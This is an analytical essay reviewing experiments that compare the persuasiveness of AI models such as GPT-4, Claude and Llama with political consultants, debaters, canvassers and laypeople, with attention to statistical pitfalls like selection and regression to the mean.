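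Plain GPT-4 led the consultants by 3.0 percentage points when arguing for the statements and by 2.4 points when arguing against them. Both leads were statistically significant, but they hide a large difference between left-leaning and right-leaning messages:

| Position argued | Usual political side | GPT-4's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | Right | +4.1 pp |
| Deportations are a good solution | Right | +3.4 pp |
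| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | Right | +6.3 pp |
| US elections are not rigged | Left | +0.9 pp |
| Deportations are not a good solution | Left | −0.1 pp |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | +1.5 pp |

GPT-4's advantage over the consultants averaged about 4.6 points on the right-leaning positions and 0.8 on the left-leaning ones, where none of the three differences was significant. All eight consultants were Democrats; the researchers had found it difficult to recruit conservatives.

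The obvious explanation is that Democrats are worse at arguing for Republican positions. They may have put less effort into the right-leaning messages, although these were about as long as their left-leaning ones. Length is a poor measure of effort, and a consultant who tried hard to argue for deportations could still misjudge what would persuade people. Salvi and colleagues found no significant sign that lay debaters did worse on sides they disagreed with, but that may not hold for partisan professionals arguing about deportations.

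Chance may also have contributed, since each row depends on only three human messages. If the true effects of such messages vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, that variation alone gives each row a margin of error of about ±2.3 points. But GPT-4's lead was larger on the right-leaning side of all three issues, so one or two bad messages are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The left-leaning rows are the most relevant to a Democratic campaign deciding whether to use AI, because its consultants would be writing what they normally write. GPT-4 was clearly competitive in these rows, but the reported significance levels imply margins of error of roughly ±2 to ±3 points, so the data can't establish a tie or rule out a modest lead for either GPT-4 or the consultants. The experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 would do against a Republican firm writing Republican messages.

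The consultants may also have been working below their usual standard. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues note that professionals may be more used to writing slogans, speeches and debate rebuttals than messages of 8 to 12 sentences. Professionals may also usually work in teams, or spend weeks or months on their material. The result is best understood as a comparison with what individual consultants wrote for a research study, which may be quite different from what their firms would deliver to a paying client.

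Zhang and Gosline worked with a large consulting firm on their 2023 study, *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, in which professional content creators and GPT-4 wrote product advertisements and persuasive campaign text. Readers rated the AI's content higher in quality. Telling readers who had written each text did not reverse the gap but narrowed it, mainly because they thought better of a text when they knew a human expert had written it. The study measured perceived quality, not sales or changes of mind.

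### Can practitioners tell which messages work?

Using professionals as a high bar assumes that experience makes people better at persuasion. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested part of this assumption in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024). They measured the effects of 172 campaign messages about 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, and asked political practitioners and laypeople to predict those effects.

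Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade, and even highly experienced practitioners did poorly. The laypeople expected the messages to have much larger effects than they did. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the laypeople's.

This is less surprising given that practitioners rarely get clear feedback. They see how a campaign turned out, but not how it would have turned out with a different message. Illinois Newsroom's *Pro-vaccine messages touting safety & scary COVID stats can backfire* gives an example from the vaccine rollout. Early demand was so high that a campaign's messages could seem to be working when people already wanted the vaccine. Someone could run several campaigns like that and gain confidence without getting better at persuading people.

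But predicting which message will work is a different skill from writing one. Professionals may reliably avoid mistakes that amateurs make, such as insulting the reader or burying the main point, and so write better messages on average. Messages from real campaigns presumably avoid these mistakes already, and the remaining differences between them may be small and hard for anyone to predict. So practitioners' poor predictions don't prove that they write no better than crowdworkers, but they do make it unsafe to assume that practitioners write better just because of their job.

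The finding also casts doubt on the common practice of strengthening a human baseline by letting professionals submit the draft they think is best. If they can barely predict which drafts will persuade, their choice will be only slightly more persuasive, on average, than a draft picked at random.

This is compatible with the propaganda experiment, in which human selection helped GPT-3. GPT-3 produced many obvious failures, and anyone fluent in English can discard a message that is off topic or makes no sense. Newer models produce far fewer obvious failures, and choosing between several competent messages is much harder. To find the most persuasive of ten good drafts, whether written by a consultant or an AI, researchers would have to test them on readers.

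## Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners against the same AI

It is hard to tell from separate studies which humans are the toughest opponents, because the studies use different AIs, topics and outcome measures. For example, one study measured GPT-4's lead over political consultants in attitude points, while another measured GPT-4.5's lead over behavioural scientists in shares of a 10-cent bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues had laypeople, debaters and canvassers argue on the same platform, about the same issues, against similar AI models, so their study is the best evidence so far on how much the choice of humans changes the result.

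The study is a preprint and has not yet been published in a journal. The researchers first posted it in June 2026, then revised and retitled it and added a follow-up survey from September. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supported the work.

### One platform for every group

The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in total. Three experiments measured attitudes towards ten UK policy stances, and the fourth measured donations to a charity.

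Human persuaders logged in during set four-hour windows to make live matching possible. The two sides took strict turns, up to ten, and the persuadee could leave after the second. Human persuaders couldn't start typing until the persuadee had replied.

Live matching could have spoiled the random assignment. Persuadees assigned to a human sometimes found nobody free, and people who give up waiting may differ from people who stay. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the failed matches didn't change who ended up in the analysis, and that the longer wait didn't alter the AI's advantage. In the first two experiments, persuadees who had talked to a human were more likely to quit before the final rating. To check whether this could have produced the AI's lead, the researchers calculated Lee bounds. This method removes people from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same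 share, once by removing the most persuaded and once by removing the least persuaded. The AI stayed ahead even when the most persuaded people were removed from its group.

The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not every model took part in every experiment. In the policy experiments, the researchers instructed each model to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. That research, described in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, tested 19 models on more than 76,000 participants. It amounts to a great deal of preparation for the AI, which we should weigh against the hours the human persuaders spent preparing.

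The humans lost to the AI, and giving them its instruction to stick to facts probably wouldn't have helped much. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and people who are good at telling stories may be bad at citing statistics.

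### Who the humans were

| Human group | Persuaders | Pay and prizes | Notice and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | No time to prepare |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Tiered prize pool | Four-round selection tournament |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £1,000 cash bonuses on offer | About eight hours of paid research; about five practice conversations |
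| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; same prize pool as the selected laypeople | Issues seven days in advance; a median of about 10,000 career conversations |

The selected laypeople came from Prolific, like the random ones, but had got through an online persuasion tournament. They were the only group the researchers chose for results in persuasion itself. Their tournament results are close to a demonstration of persuasive power, which was missing from the studies of consultants and behavioural scientists.

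The debaters included four world champions and eleven continental champions. Their titles came from winning over debate judges, which may not take the same skill as changing a stranger's mind in a chat window. About an hour and a half of practice conversations were meant to help with this, and let the debaters get used to the interface and to how Prolific participants respond. However, they received no feedback on whether they had persuaded anyone.

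The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm. Hackenburg and colleagues chose canvassers partly because earlier field experiments had found that canvassers can durably shift political attitudes through long personal conversations. Those experiments involved political canvassers, though, and charity fundraisers may not have the same skills.

### The gap narrows but doesn't close

| Human group | Human effect | AI advantage | Human effect as a share of the AI's |
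|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp | +8.2 pp | 36% |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 pp | +5.6 pp | 56% |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | +4.6 pp | 64% |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | +5.9 pp | 54% |

The AI beat every group, and its effect was close to 13 percentage points in each comparison, so almost all of the variation in its advantage came from differences between the human groups. The AI would have appeared nearly three times as persuasive as humans in a study that recruited only random laypeople, but about one and a half times as persuasive in one that recruited only elite debaters.

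The differences between the stronger human groups are small compared with the uncertainty. Each AI advantage has a margin of error of about 1.5 pp, so the difference between two human groups has a margin of roughly 2 pp. The selected laypeople's 2.5-point lead over the random ones is probably real, but the debaters' 1.1-point lead over the selected laypeople and the canvassers' 0.3-point deficit could easily be due to chance.

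Laypeople who had done well in an online tournament came surprisingly close to a group that included world champions. This suggests that testing people on the task itself may find good persuaders about as well as recruiting famous ones. Other researchers could also copy a tournament much more easily, since few can recruit four world champions.

The canvassers' result is more puzzling, because they did no better than the selected laypeople despite having far more experience than anyone else in the study. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations. One possible reason is that canvassers usually work in person, where they can use their voice and facial expressions and see how the other person is reacting, none of which is possible in a text chat. Another is that canvassers who raise funds find out within minutes whether someone will donate, but rarely learn whether they have changed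 anyone's mind about a government policy.

The sample was also narrow, with 19 canvassers. The target was about a thousand conversations, so each canvasser must have held around 50, which is plenty for estimating how well these particular people did. The 95% interval for their effect was 5.4 to 8.5 pp, but it doesn't account for the different training that canvassers at another firm may have had.

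Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that others, such as experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, might do better than anyone they recruited. They also note that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, whereas much real persuasion by text happens between friends or between doctors and patients. An AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone the person already trusts.

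The AI's advantage was quite robust among the persuadees, appearing in 45 of 49 subgroups and in people's first sessions as well as later ones. Comparing first sessions with later ones is useful because many persuadees took part several times, each time on a different issue, and might have become used to the AI's style. The data and code are public, so outside researchers can rerun the analysis, but they can read only 24 example transcripts. AISI doesn't let its researchers share the others, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. This makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether the debaters argued as well as their records suggest.

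### Why the steps between groups don't isolate skill

The groups differed in more than skill. For example, the debaters had extra pay and research time. The 2.5 points in the table for being a tournament winner and the further 1.1 for being an elite debater therefore can't be attributed to skill alone.

The selected laypeople had been through four rounds of the tournament, so they had practised on real persuadees and knew the platform. They were also competing for larger prizes. Even if the tournament had chosen them at random, they might have done better than unprepared newcomers earning £12 an hour. The 2.5-point difference is the combined effect of selection, practice and money.

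The debaters had the advantage of choosing the issues, but the AI and the other human groups then argued about the same ones. If the debaters picked stances they found easy to defend, those stances may have been easy for the AI as well.

The canvassers had a week's notice and were paid almost twelve times the random laypeople's hourly rate, the highest comparable rate in the study. They still did slightly worse than the debaters. Pay alone is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, but we can't tell how much it contributed, because the canvassers also differed in training and took part in a later experiment.

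To isolate skill, researchers would have to hold the other conditions constant. They could give random laypeople the debaters' bonuses, research time and practice, or pay some debaters £12 an hour and have them start without preparation. If the laypeople reached 7 or 8 points, most of the debaters' lead would come from preparation and incentives. If they stayed near 5, it would mostly come from ability. The second experiment gave debaters extra coaching, and they still lost to an unrestricted AI, but it included no coached laypeople.

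### Raising money for Save the Children

Policy arguments may be an unfair test for professional fundraisers, so the fourth experiment used a subject the canvassers knew well. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and asked them to raise money for the same charity. Each of the 2,888 persuadees talked to a canvasser, an AI or the neutral control chatbot, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 10 minutes.

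The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pp relative to the control group (95% interval 1.5 to 11.6), or just under seven pence per persuadee. The AI increased them by 21.3 pp (16.6 to 26.0), an advantage of 14.7 pp over the canvassers (11.3 to 18.1). According to the abstract, the AI was more than three times as effective. This ratio is less reliable than the difference in pence because the canvassers' effect could be as small as 1.5 pp or as large as 11.6 pp, and dividing by it gives a very uncertain result.

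The share of persuadees who donated was 6.0 pp higher with the AI than with canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pp larger. The gift sizes aren't perfectly comparable, because the AI may have persuaded some reluctant people to donate who would have given nothing to a canvasser.

The AI was a stronger opponent here than in the policy experiments, where the researchers averaged over several models. In the donation experiment they used only Claude Opus 4.6, which had consistently performed best. They also had it explain in concrete terms what an individual donation achieves, a strategy that had worked well in an earlier study of political action. The contest was therefore between the best available AI and a group of ordinary working professionals. A charity would probably face the same choice, since it can use the best model in every conversation but not its best canvasser.

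However, persuadees were only giving away a bonus of at most £1 that they had just received, and they had already agreed to spend time in an online study. Real fundraisers ask people for their own money and first have to get them to stop and listen. The canvassers' professional skill may lie partly in getting people's attention, which the experiment did not test.

### The September 2026 follow-up

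In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the persuadees back. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again five to ten months after their conversations.

| Attitudes of people who returned | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |
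| AI advantage | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI was still ahead, but it had lost most of its effect and almost three-quarters of its advantage. The human effect was no longer detectable, but the interval extends to 1.9 pp, so some effect may have remained. These figures pool all the human groups, so they don't show whether the debaters' effect lasted longer than the random laypeople's.

The donation result didn't last. About four and a half months later, the persuadees from the fourth experiment received another £1 bonus and could again donate to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The estimated AI advantage was 1.4 pp (interval −2.2 to 5.0), which is consistent with a modest lead but not with one close to the original 14.7 pp.

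The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and only some of the persuadees returned. People who had talked to an AI about policy were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and the attitude result held after several checks for differences between the people who came back. An effect that lasts for months is also evidence that persuadees hadn't only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

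How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. A charity that collects donations at the end of the conversation keeps the money even if the effect fades later. A political campaign that talks to voters in spring needs the effect to last until election day. If the results carry over to such a campaign, the choice between an AI and human volunteers would make a difference of about 1.5 points per conversation, much less than the AI's lead right after the chat.

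### Debates with judges

Experienced debaters have done better in contests where other people judge the arguments. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Each debate had six turns, and five independent raters assessed an anonymized version, picked a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

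The AI won 51.2% of the time, about even, but ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average performance score, ahead of 15 humans. The raters generally gave it higher marks for presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but similar marks on most matters of substance, including evidence and convincingness. Good presentation may therefore have raised its average score without winning it many more debates.

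Neither number is very precise. With five raters for each of 100 debates, 51.2% corresponds to 256 of 500 verdicts. The margin of error would be about 4 points if all 500 verdicts were independent, and nearly 10 if the five raters of each debate always agreed. The ranking is also uncertain because each human had only about five debates on average. Some of the five humans above the AI may have just been lucky.

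The result looks very different from the AI's clear win over elite debaters in the later study. Some of the difference presumably comes from the models, since Llama 3.1 is older than the models Hackenburg and colleagues used. But win rates also make an advantage look smaller than it does in points of attitude. Suppose that the AI's average lead over elite debaters is 4.6 points, and that individual raters vary around this average with a standard deviation of 20 points. If each rater votes for whichever side moved them more, the AI wins about 59% of the votes, which couldn't be reliably distinguished from 51.2% in a contest with a 10-point margin.

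This calculation assumes that raters vote for the side that moved them, but they don't have to. A debate judge decides who argued better, and can award the debate to a side while still disagreeing with it, whereas the persuadees in the text conversations reported their own opinions. A judge must also pick a winner even if neither side changed anyone's mind, so a win rate can't show how persuasive either side was.

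The task is different for debaters too. In a debate, an opponent attacks every argument, and a debater may lose by leaving an attack unanswered. In a text conversation, only the persuadee argues the other side, and the persuader has to address that person's particular concerns. A debater can be excellent at rebuttal and still fail to notice that the persuadee objects to a policy for reasons that never come up in tournaments.

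Ratings of debate quality also combine several things. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tests how well AI models can judge debate speeches, using more than 600 speeches rated by people. Its limitations section notes that each rating merges relevance, style, factuality and argument strength into one score, so a more polished style alone can raise it.

Quality and persuasion are related. Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters for their own position before and after each debate, and found that it tended to shift towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether AI or human. Better arguments may have changed the raters' minds, or raters who had come to agree with one side may then have decided that it had argued better. The same ambiguity arises in the donation experiment, where persuadees rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them. Hackenburg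 and colleagues suggest that these uniformly higher ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

Some contests also use AI judges. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) evaluated Agent4Debate, a system in which several AI agents work together on a debate. The study recruited ten human debaters, collected 200 matches involving humans and AI systems, and ranked the competitors using both human judges and an automated judge called Debatrix. It concluded that Agent4Debate was comparable to the humans. In the tests for *Debatable Intelligence*, larger AI judges often agreed with human ratings of individual speeches but tended to be harsher, especially on weaker ones. An AI judge with this tendency could exaggerate the gap between a consistently polished AI and the least polished humans.

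### IBM's Project Debater

The best-known contest of this kind predates today's chatbots. IBM's Project Debater built its speeches by searching an archive of 400 million newspaper articles and Wikipedia pages. In February 2019, it debated Harish Natarajan, a former European champion and world finalist, in front of about 800 people in San Francisco. Project Debater argued for the motion that governments should subsidize preschools. The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) reported that both sides had 15 minutes to prepare, and that IBM conceded defeat.

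The audience voted before and after the debate. Synced (2019) reported that support for Natarajan's side rose from 13% to 30%, while support for Project Debater's side fell from 79% to 62%. But when asked who had done more to enrich their knowledge, almost 60% of the audience chose Project Debater and 20% chose Natarajan.

VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) called the vote an apparent draw because 17% of the audience had changed their minds on each side. It seems more likely that both figures describe the same swing, since support for Project Debater's side fell by 17 points and support for Natarajan's rose by 17 points.

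Natarajan's win is weaker evidence of superior persuasion than it sounds. Since 79% of the audience already agreed with Project Debater, it could gain at most 21 percentage points, while Natarajan could gain 87. A single debate with no control group can't separate his skill from this advantage, and another human arguing against subsidies might have gained just as much.

Accounts of Project Debater's other contests disagree. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* credits it with winning one debate in 2018 and almost tying another, but a press release on Nature Asia about IBM's later research paper says it had yet to win a debate. The two may be relying on different audience questions. In 2018, Project Debater debated space exploration with Noa Ovadia, a former Israeli national champion. According to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, most of the audience thought Project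 Debater had enriched their knowledge more than she had, which someone could easily report as a win.

IBM's research paper offers better evidence than the stage debates because it covers about 80 topics. Participants scored transcripts without knowing who produced them, and only the expert debaters' opening statements scored higher than Project Debater's. Noam Slonim, who led the research, said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system was still "somewhat inferior on average" to expert human debaters.

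## Averages, percentiles and the best of many human attempts

Most contests so far have compared averages, which can't show whether AI is more persuasive than the best humans. Some researchers have therefore reported percentiles, searched for outstanding individuals or collected especially good human messages. Luck strongly influences which people or messages rank highest, so these results are easier to misread than averages.

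### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

The best-known percentile comes from the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report on OpenAI's o1 model. Its persuasion test used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

OpenAI collected posts from the forum along with persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with one of the replies and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 ratings in total. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models all scored in roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. OpenAI said that clearly superhuman performance would mean exceeding the 95th percentile.

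OpenAI defined "percentile" unusually, as the probability that a randomly selected AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly selected human one. This win rate doesn't involve ranking any writers.

OpenAI (2025) reported the same range in the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* in January 2025. By April 2025, when it published the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion as a risk category. That card gave no ChangeMyView result, so these figures describe models that are now old.

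The o1 and o3-mini reports both concluded that the model "does not outperform top human writers", but none of their persuasion tests included a group of top human writers. One test compared the model's arguments with random human replies, two had one AI model manipulate another, and the fourth compared AI models' political messages with each other. The conclusion may well have been right, but it was inferred from a win rate below 95% against the random replies. Both reports also described the models' arguments as "similarly persuasive" to human ones, which is an odd summary of a win rate of 80% or more.

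It is also unclear how strong the human replies were. OpenAI didn't define "persuasive", although it may have meant replies that had earned a delta. If so, the AI was competing against replies that had already changed the original poster's mind, which is a harder test than beating the average Reddit user. But the evaluators were other people, who might never have held the opinion, and a reply that worked because it addressed the poster's own experience could easily fail to persuade them.

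### From a win rate to the best of ten

To compare a win rate with the best human replies, we need an assumption about how much replies vary. Suppose that ratings of AI and human replies both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same standard deviation (SD), and that the AI's average is *d* standard deviations higher. Then:

$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

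Φ is the function that gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. The √2 accounts for variation in the quality of both replies. A win rate of 82%, for example, gives *d* ≈ 1.3, which means an AI reply of average quality would score higher than about 90% of human replies. The win rate is lower than 90% because the AI sometimes writes a poor reply.

Now suppose that someone collects *n* human replies and keeps the best one. Its expected score is:

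$$\text{expected best of } n = \text{mean} + e(n) \times \text{SD}$$

The multiplier *e*(*n*) grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The table shows *e*(*n*) for three values of *n*, and how often a random AI reply would beat the best of *n* human replies if it beat a random human reply 82% of the time.

| Human opponent | Expected score above the human mean | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
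| One random reply | 0 | 82% |
| Best of 3 | 0.85 SD | 64% |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 SD | 42% |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 SD | 13% |

The AI's average of 1.3 SD is a little below the expected best of ten human attempts, so the AI would lose to the best of ten more often than not. This comparison matters on the forum, where a poster may get many human replies and one good reply is enough to change their mind.

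The range OpenAI reported is wide enough to change whether the AI would be likely to beat the best of ten human attempts. At a win rate of 80%, it would do so about 38% of the time, and at 90%, about 60%. The odds are even at a win rate of roughly 86%. A win rate of 95%, the mark for clearly superhuman performance, puts the AI's average 2.3 SD above the human mean, which is still slightly below the expected best of 100 human attempts.

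These numbers depend on AI and human replies varying equally. If AI replies varied half as much as human ones, the same 82% would put the AI's average about 1.0 SD above the human mean instead of 1.3. Ratings from 1 to 5 also don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the table is a rough guide.

### Noisy scores and regression to the mean

The table also treats a reply's rating as its true quality, but people disagree a great deal about what is persuasive. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) collected crowdworkers' pairwise comparisons of 22 debaters. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, was only 0.188. The overall ranking was still very stable because individual quirks largely cancel out over many judgements, but they can strongly affect a score from one or two readers.

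Statisticians call the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences the *reliability* of the scores, *r*. It matters whenever researchers pick a winner. A message can come first because it is good, because it happened to get generous readers, or both. The good writing will still be there in the next test, but the generous readers probably won't. The winner's score therefore tends to fall when researchers test it again, which is known as regression to the mean. The true quality of the winner is, on average:

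$$\text{true score of the winner} = \text{mean} + e(n) \times \sqrt{r} \times \text{SD}$$

SD here is the spread of the true scores. The formula is the same as before when reliability is perfect, but at a reliability of 0.25, picking the top scorer gains only half as much.

Suppose ten human messages shift opinion by 6 points on average, with a true spread of 2 points. Researchers test each message on 100 readers whose answers vary by 20 points, which adds a random error of about 2 points to each message's score. Half of the variance in scores then comes from real differences between the messages, so *r* is 0.5. The winning message will typically score about 10.4 points, although its true effect is about 8.2. An AI message with a true effect of 9 points would appear to lose by 1.4 points even though it is 0.8 points more persuasive.

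Researchers can avoid this problem by using half of their participants to choose the best human message and the other half to compare it with the AI's message. The first half's scores don't count towards the result.

Noise affects OpenAI's percentile too, but in the opposite direction. Random variation in ratings moves any win rate towards 50%, so an AI that wins 82% of the time on noisy ratings has a larger lead in true quality than it appears to. If the reliability of the ratings were 0.5, the truly best of ten human replies would be only about 1.1 SD above the human mean on the rating scale, below the AI's average of 1.3. The best of ten would exceed the AI's average only if the reliability were above roughly 0.7, which seems high for individual judgements of persuasiveness. OpenAI didn't report how closely its evaluators agreed, so we can't tell whether its models were really behind the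 best of ten.

### What the 2026 tournament selected for

Hackenburg and colleagues found their selected laypeople through a three-week tournament before the first experiment. Its 1,154 entrants held 9,475 conversations. Those with the highest estimated persuasive ability advanced in each of the four rounds. The researchers invited about the top 10% to face the AI, and 87 took part.

The researchers measured the selected laypeople's effect of 7.2 percentage points in new conversations after the tournament, so lucky tournament scores don't inflate it. Selection, practice and money may all have contributed to their 2.5-point lead over the random laypeople, but judging from the numbers, selection seems to explain only part of it, and possibly very little.

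One conversation is weak evidence of a persuader's ability. Judging from the published margins of error, the outcomes of individual conversations vary by roughly 20 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader. The selected laypeople held an average of 13 tournament conversations each, so each person's average had a standard error of about 5.5 points. The researchers estimate that true ability varied by only 0.7 points within a group.

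If the entrants differed by 0.7 points, the reliability of a 13-conversation average is under 2%. Picking the top 10% would have raised the group's average by about 1.2 points with perfect knowledge of everyone's ability, but by only about 0.15 points based on 13 conversations each. Reaching a reliability of 50% would take roughly 800 conversations per entrant.

The estimate of 0.7 is uncertain. The researchers' model found no spread among the elite debaters, but their results for the selected laypeople imply a spread of about 2 points. If the entrants had a spread of 2 points, selection through the tournament would have added about 1.2 points, or about half of the observed difference. For selection to explain all 2.5 points, the spread would have to be about 3 points. These calculations treat the four rounds as a single test, but a more exact version is unlikely to close such a large gap.

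Pay and practice could easily account for the rest. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the selected laypeople earned £24 an hour, twice the random ones' rate, and got four days' notice of the issues. The top four persuaders could win between £250 and £1,000. There was also a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to the AI, which averaged about £8. The selected laypeople had also spent about three hours in live conversations during the tournament, although the only feedback they got was whether they had advanced.

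The tournament may therefore have worked better as training and motivation than as a search for talent. Researchers could test this by inviting some of the eliminated entrants back with the same pay and notice as the winners. If they did nearly as well, other studies could skip the elimination rounds and spend the money on practice.

### Did any individual beat the AI?

A group's average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters were assessed both before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

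This sounds like strong evidence that nobody in the study was better than the AI. But the researchers used a method called *shrinkage*, which pulls each person's raw average towards the average of their group:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{group mean} + r \times (\text{raw average} - \text{group mean})$$

Shrinkage is sensible because an extreme average from a few conversations is usually mostly luck. The less reliable a debater's raw average, the further shrinkage moves it toward the group's average. The coached debaters held about 25 conversations each, which gives a reliability of around 3% if true ability varies by 0.7 points. A debater whose raw average was 10 points above the group's would then be estimated at only 0.3 points above it. This is why the highest estimate was just 0.2 points above the coached debaters' average of 9.7.

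The shrinkage is so strong that no plausible raw score would have put anyone's estimate above the AI. The finding that none of the 318 people exceeded it therefore adds little to the estimate that persuaders vary by 0.7 points. If that estimate is right, it is very unlikely that any individual beats the AI, but if it is too low, the estimates for the best persuaders are too low as well.

Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without shrinkage, and three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average. Chance alone would produce about 16 if every human were exactly as persuasive as the AI, but most were probably several points worse, so it should produce far fewer. The three high scores therefore don't rule out a handful of exceptional persuaders. The test could also easily have missed one, since a coached debater who was truly 3 points more persuasive than the AI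 would have had less than a 20% chance of showing a significant lead in 25 conversations.

The spread of ability within whole groups gives a better reason to doubt that the sample hid someone who could beat the AI. Even if the spread among selected laypeople is 2 points rather than 0.7, the best of 87 would have an expected effect of about 12 points, still below the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated that a new persuader from any of their groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the AI. The calculation assumes that ability follows a bell curve, so it could miss a very rare person who is far better than everyone else. Finding such a person would require several hundred more conversations from each of the most promising candidates.

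### The best person and the best message

An AI can be more persuasive on average than nearly every person even if many of its individual messages or conversations are less persuasive than human ones. Suppose the AI leads random laypeople by 8.2 points on average, as it did in the experiments, and the effects of individual conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points for both the AI and the humans. A random AI conversation would then shift opinion further than a random human one only about 61% of the time, which would put the AI at the 61st percentile as the ChangeMyView test defines it. The experiments that found the 8.2-point lead nevertheless suggest that almost no layperson is as persuasive as the AI on average.

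These figures are compatible because most of the variation comes from things other than the persuader's skill, such as who they are talking to. In a single chat, a mediocre persuader whose partner is ready to change their mind can do better than an excellent one whose partner isn't. Readers should therefore check whether a percentile refers to people or to single attempts before comparing it with another study's.

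Whether the best person or the best message matters more depends on the use. A charity that holds live conversations needs people who are reliably good, because it can't reuse a successful conversation with a different donor. A campaign that sends the same leaflet to a million homes needs only one excellent text, so its author doesn't have to be consistently good.

This makes it tempting to collect human messages that have already proved popular, and social media is an easy source. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) compared AI-written anti-vaping messages with human tweets. Gullison and Fu used six vaccine messages, mostly tweets, as the originals for ChatGPT to rework.

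Shares are a poor measure of persuasion, so a baseline made up of the most-shared tweets may be weaker than it sounds. A tweet gets more shares if its author has more followers, and people mostly share what they already agree with. A tweet that supporters love and everyone else dislikes could be shared thousands of times without persuading anyone.

A delta on r/ChangeMyView is closer to the right outcome, because it records that someone changed their view. But it comes from one reader, the original poster, so using deltas to find replies that would persuade other people amounts to pretesting each reply on one person.

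A proper pretest needs many readers for each message. If messages differ by 2 points in true effect and readers' answers vary by 20, the pretest needs about 100 readers per message to reach 50% reliability. With three readers per message, as in Anthropic's 2024 comparison, reliability would be about 3%. Choosing the best of the three human arguments for each of Anthropic's claims would therefore have been only slightly better than choosing at random.

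### Selecting on the AI's side

Researchers can also choose the best of several AI attempts, often without describing it as selection. They may try several prompts, test several models or generate many messages and discard the weak ones, as Karinshak and colleagues did with GPT-3's vaccine posts.

Gullison and Fu tried different prompts before their survey and chose one that asked ChatGPT to make each message more interesting, because it changed the original messages the most. The amount of change may have little to do with how convincing the results were. Still, the selection gave the AI several attempts at a version that readers would notice, while each human author had only one existing text.

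AI winners are also subject to regression to the mean, so a configuration chosen for having the highest of several scores is likely to score lower in the next test. *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024) compared AI agents with different personalities and levels of grammatical sophistication. An agent earned three points if a participant adopted its opinion. Otherwise, it earned the number of points by which the participant's confidence fell. The best configuration averaged about 2.1 out of 3, which the researchers reported as 71% persuasive. They warned that such scores may not predict future performance.

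Hackenburg and colleagues handled this better. They also used past results to choose their AI's strategy and, for the donation contest, its model, but they tested both on new conversations, so lucky earlier scores couldn't inflate the AI's result. The AI still benefited from the selection, as the selected laypeople did from theirs.

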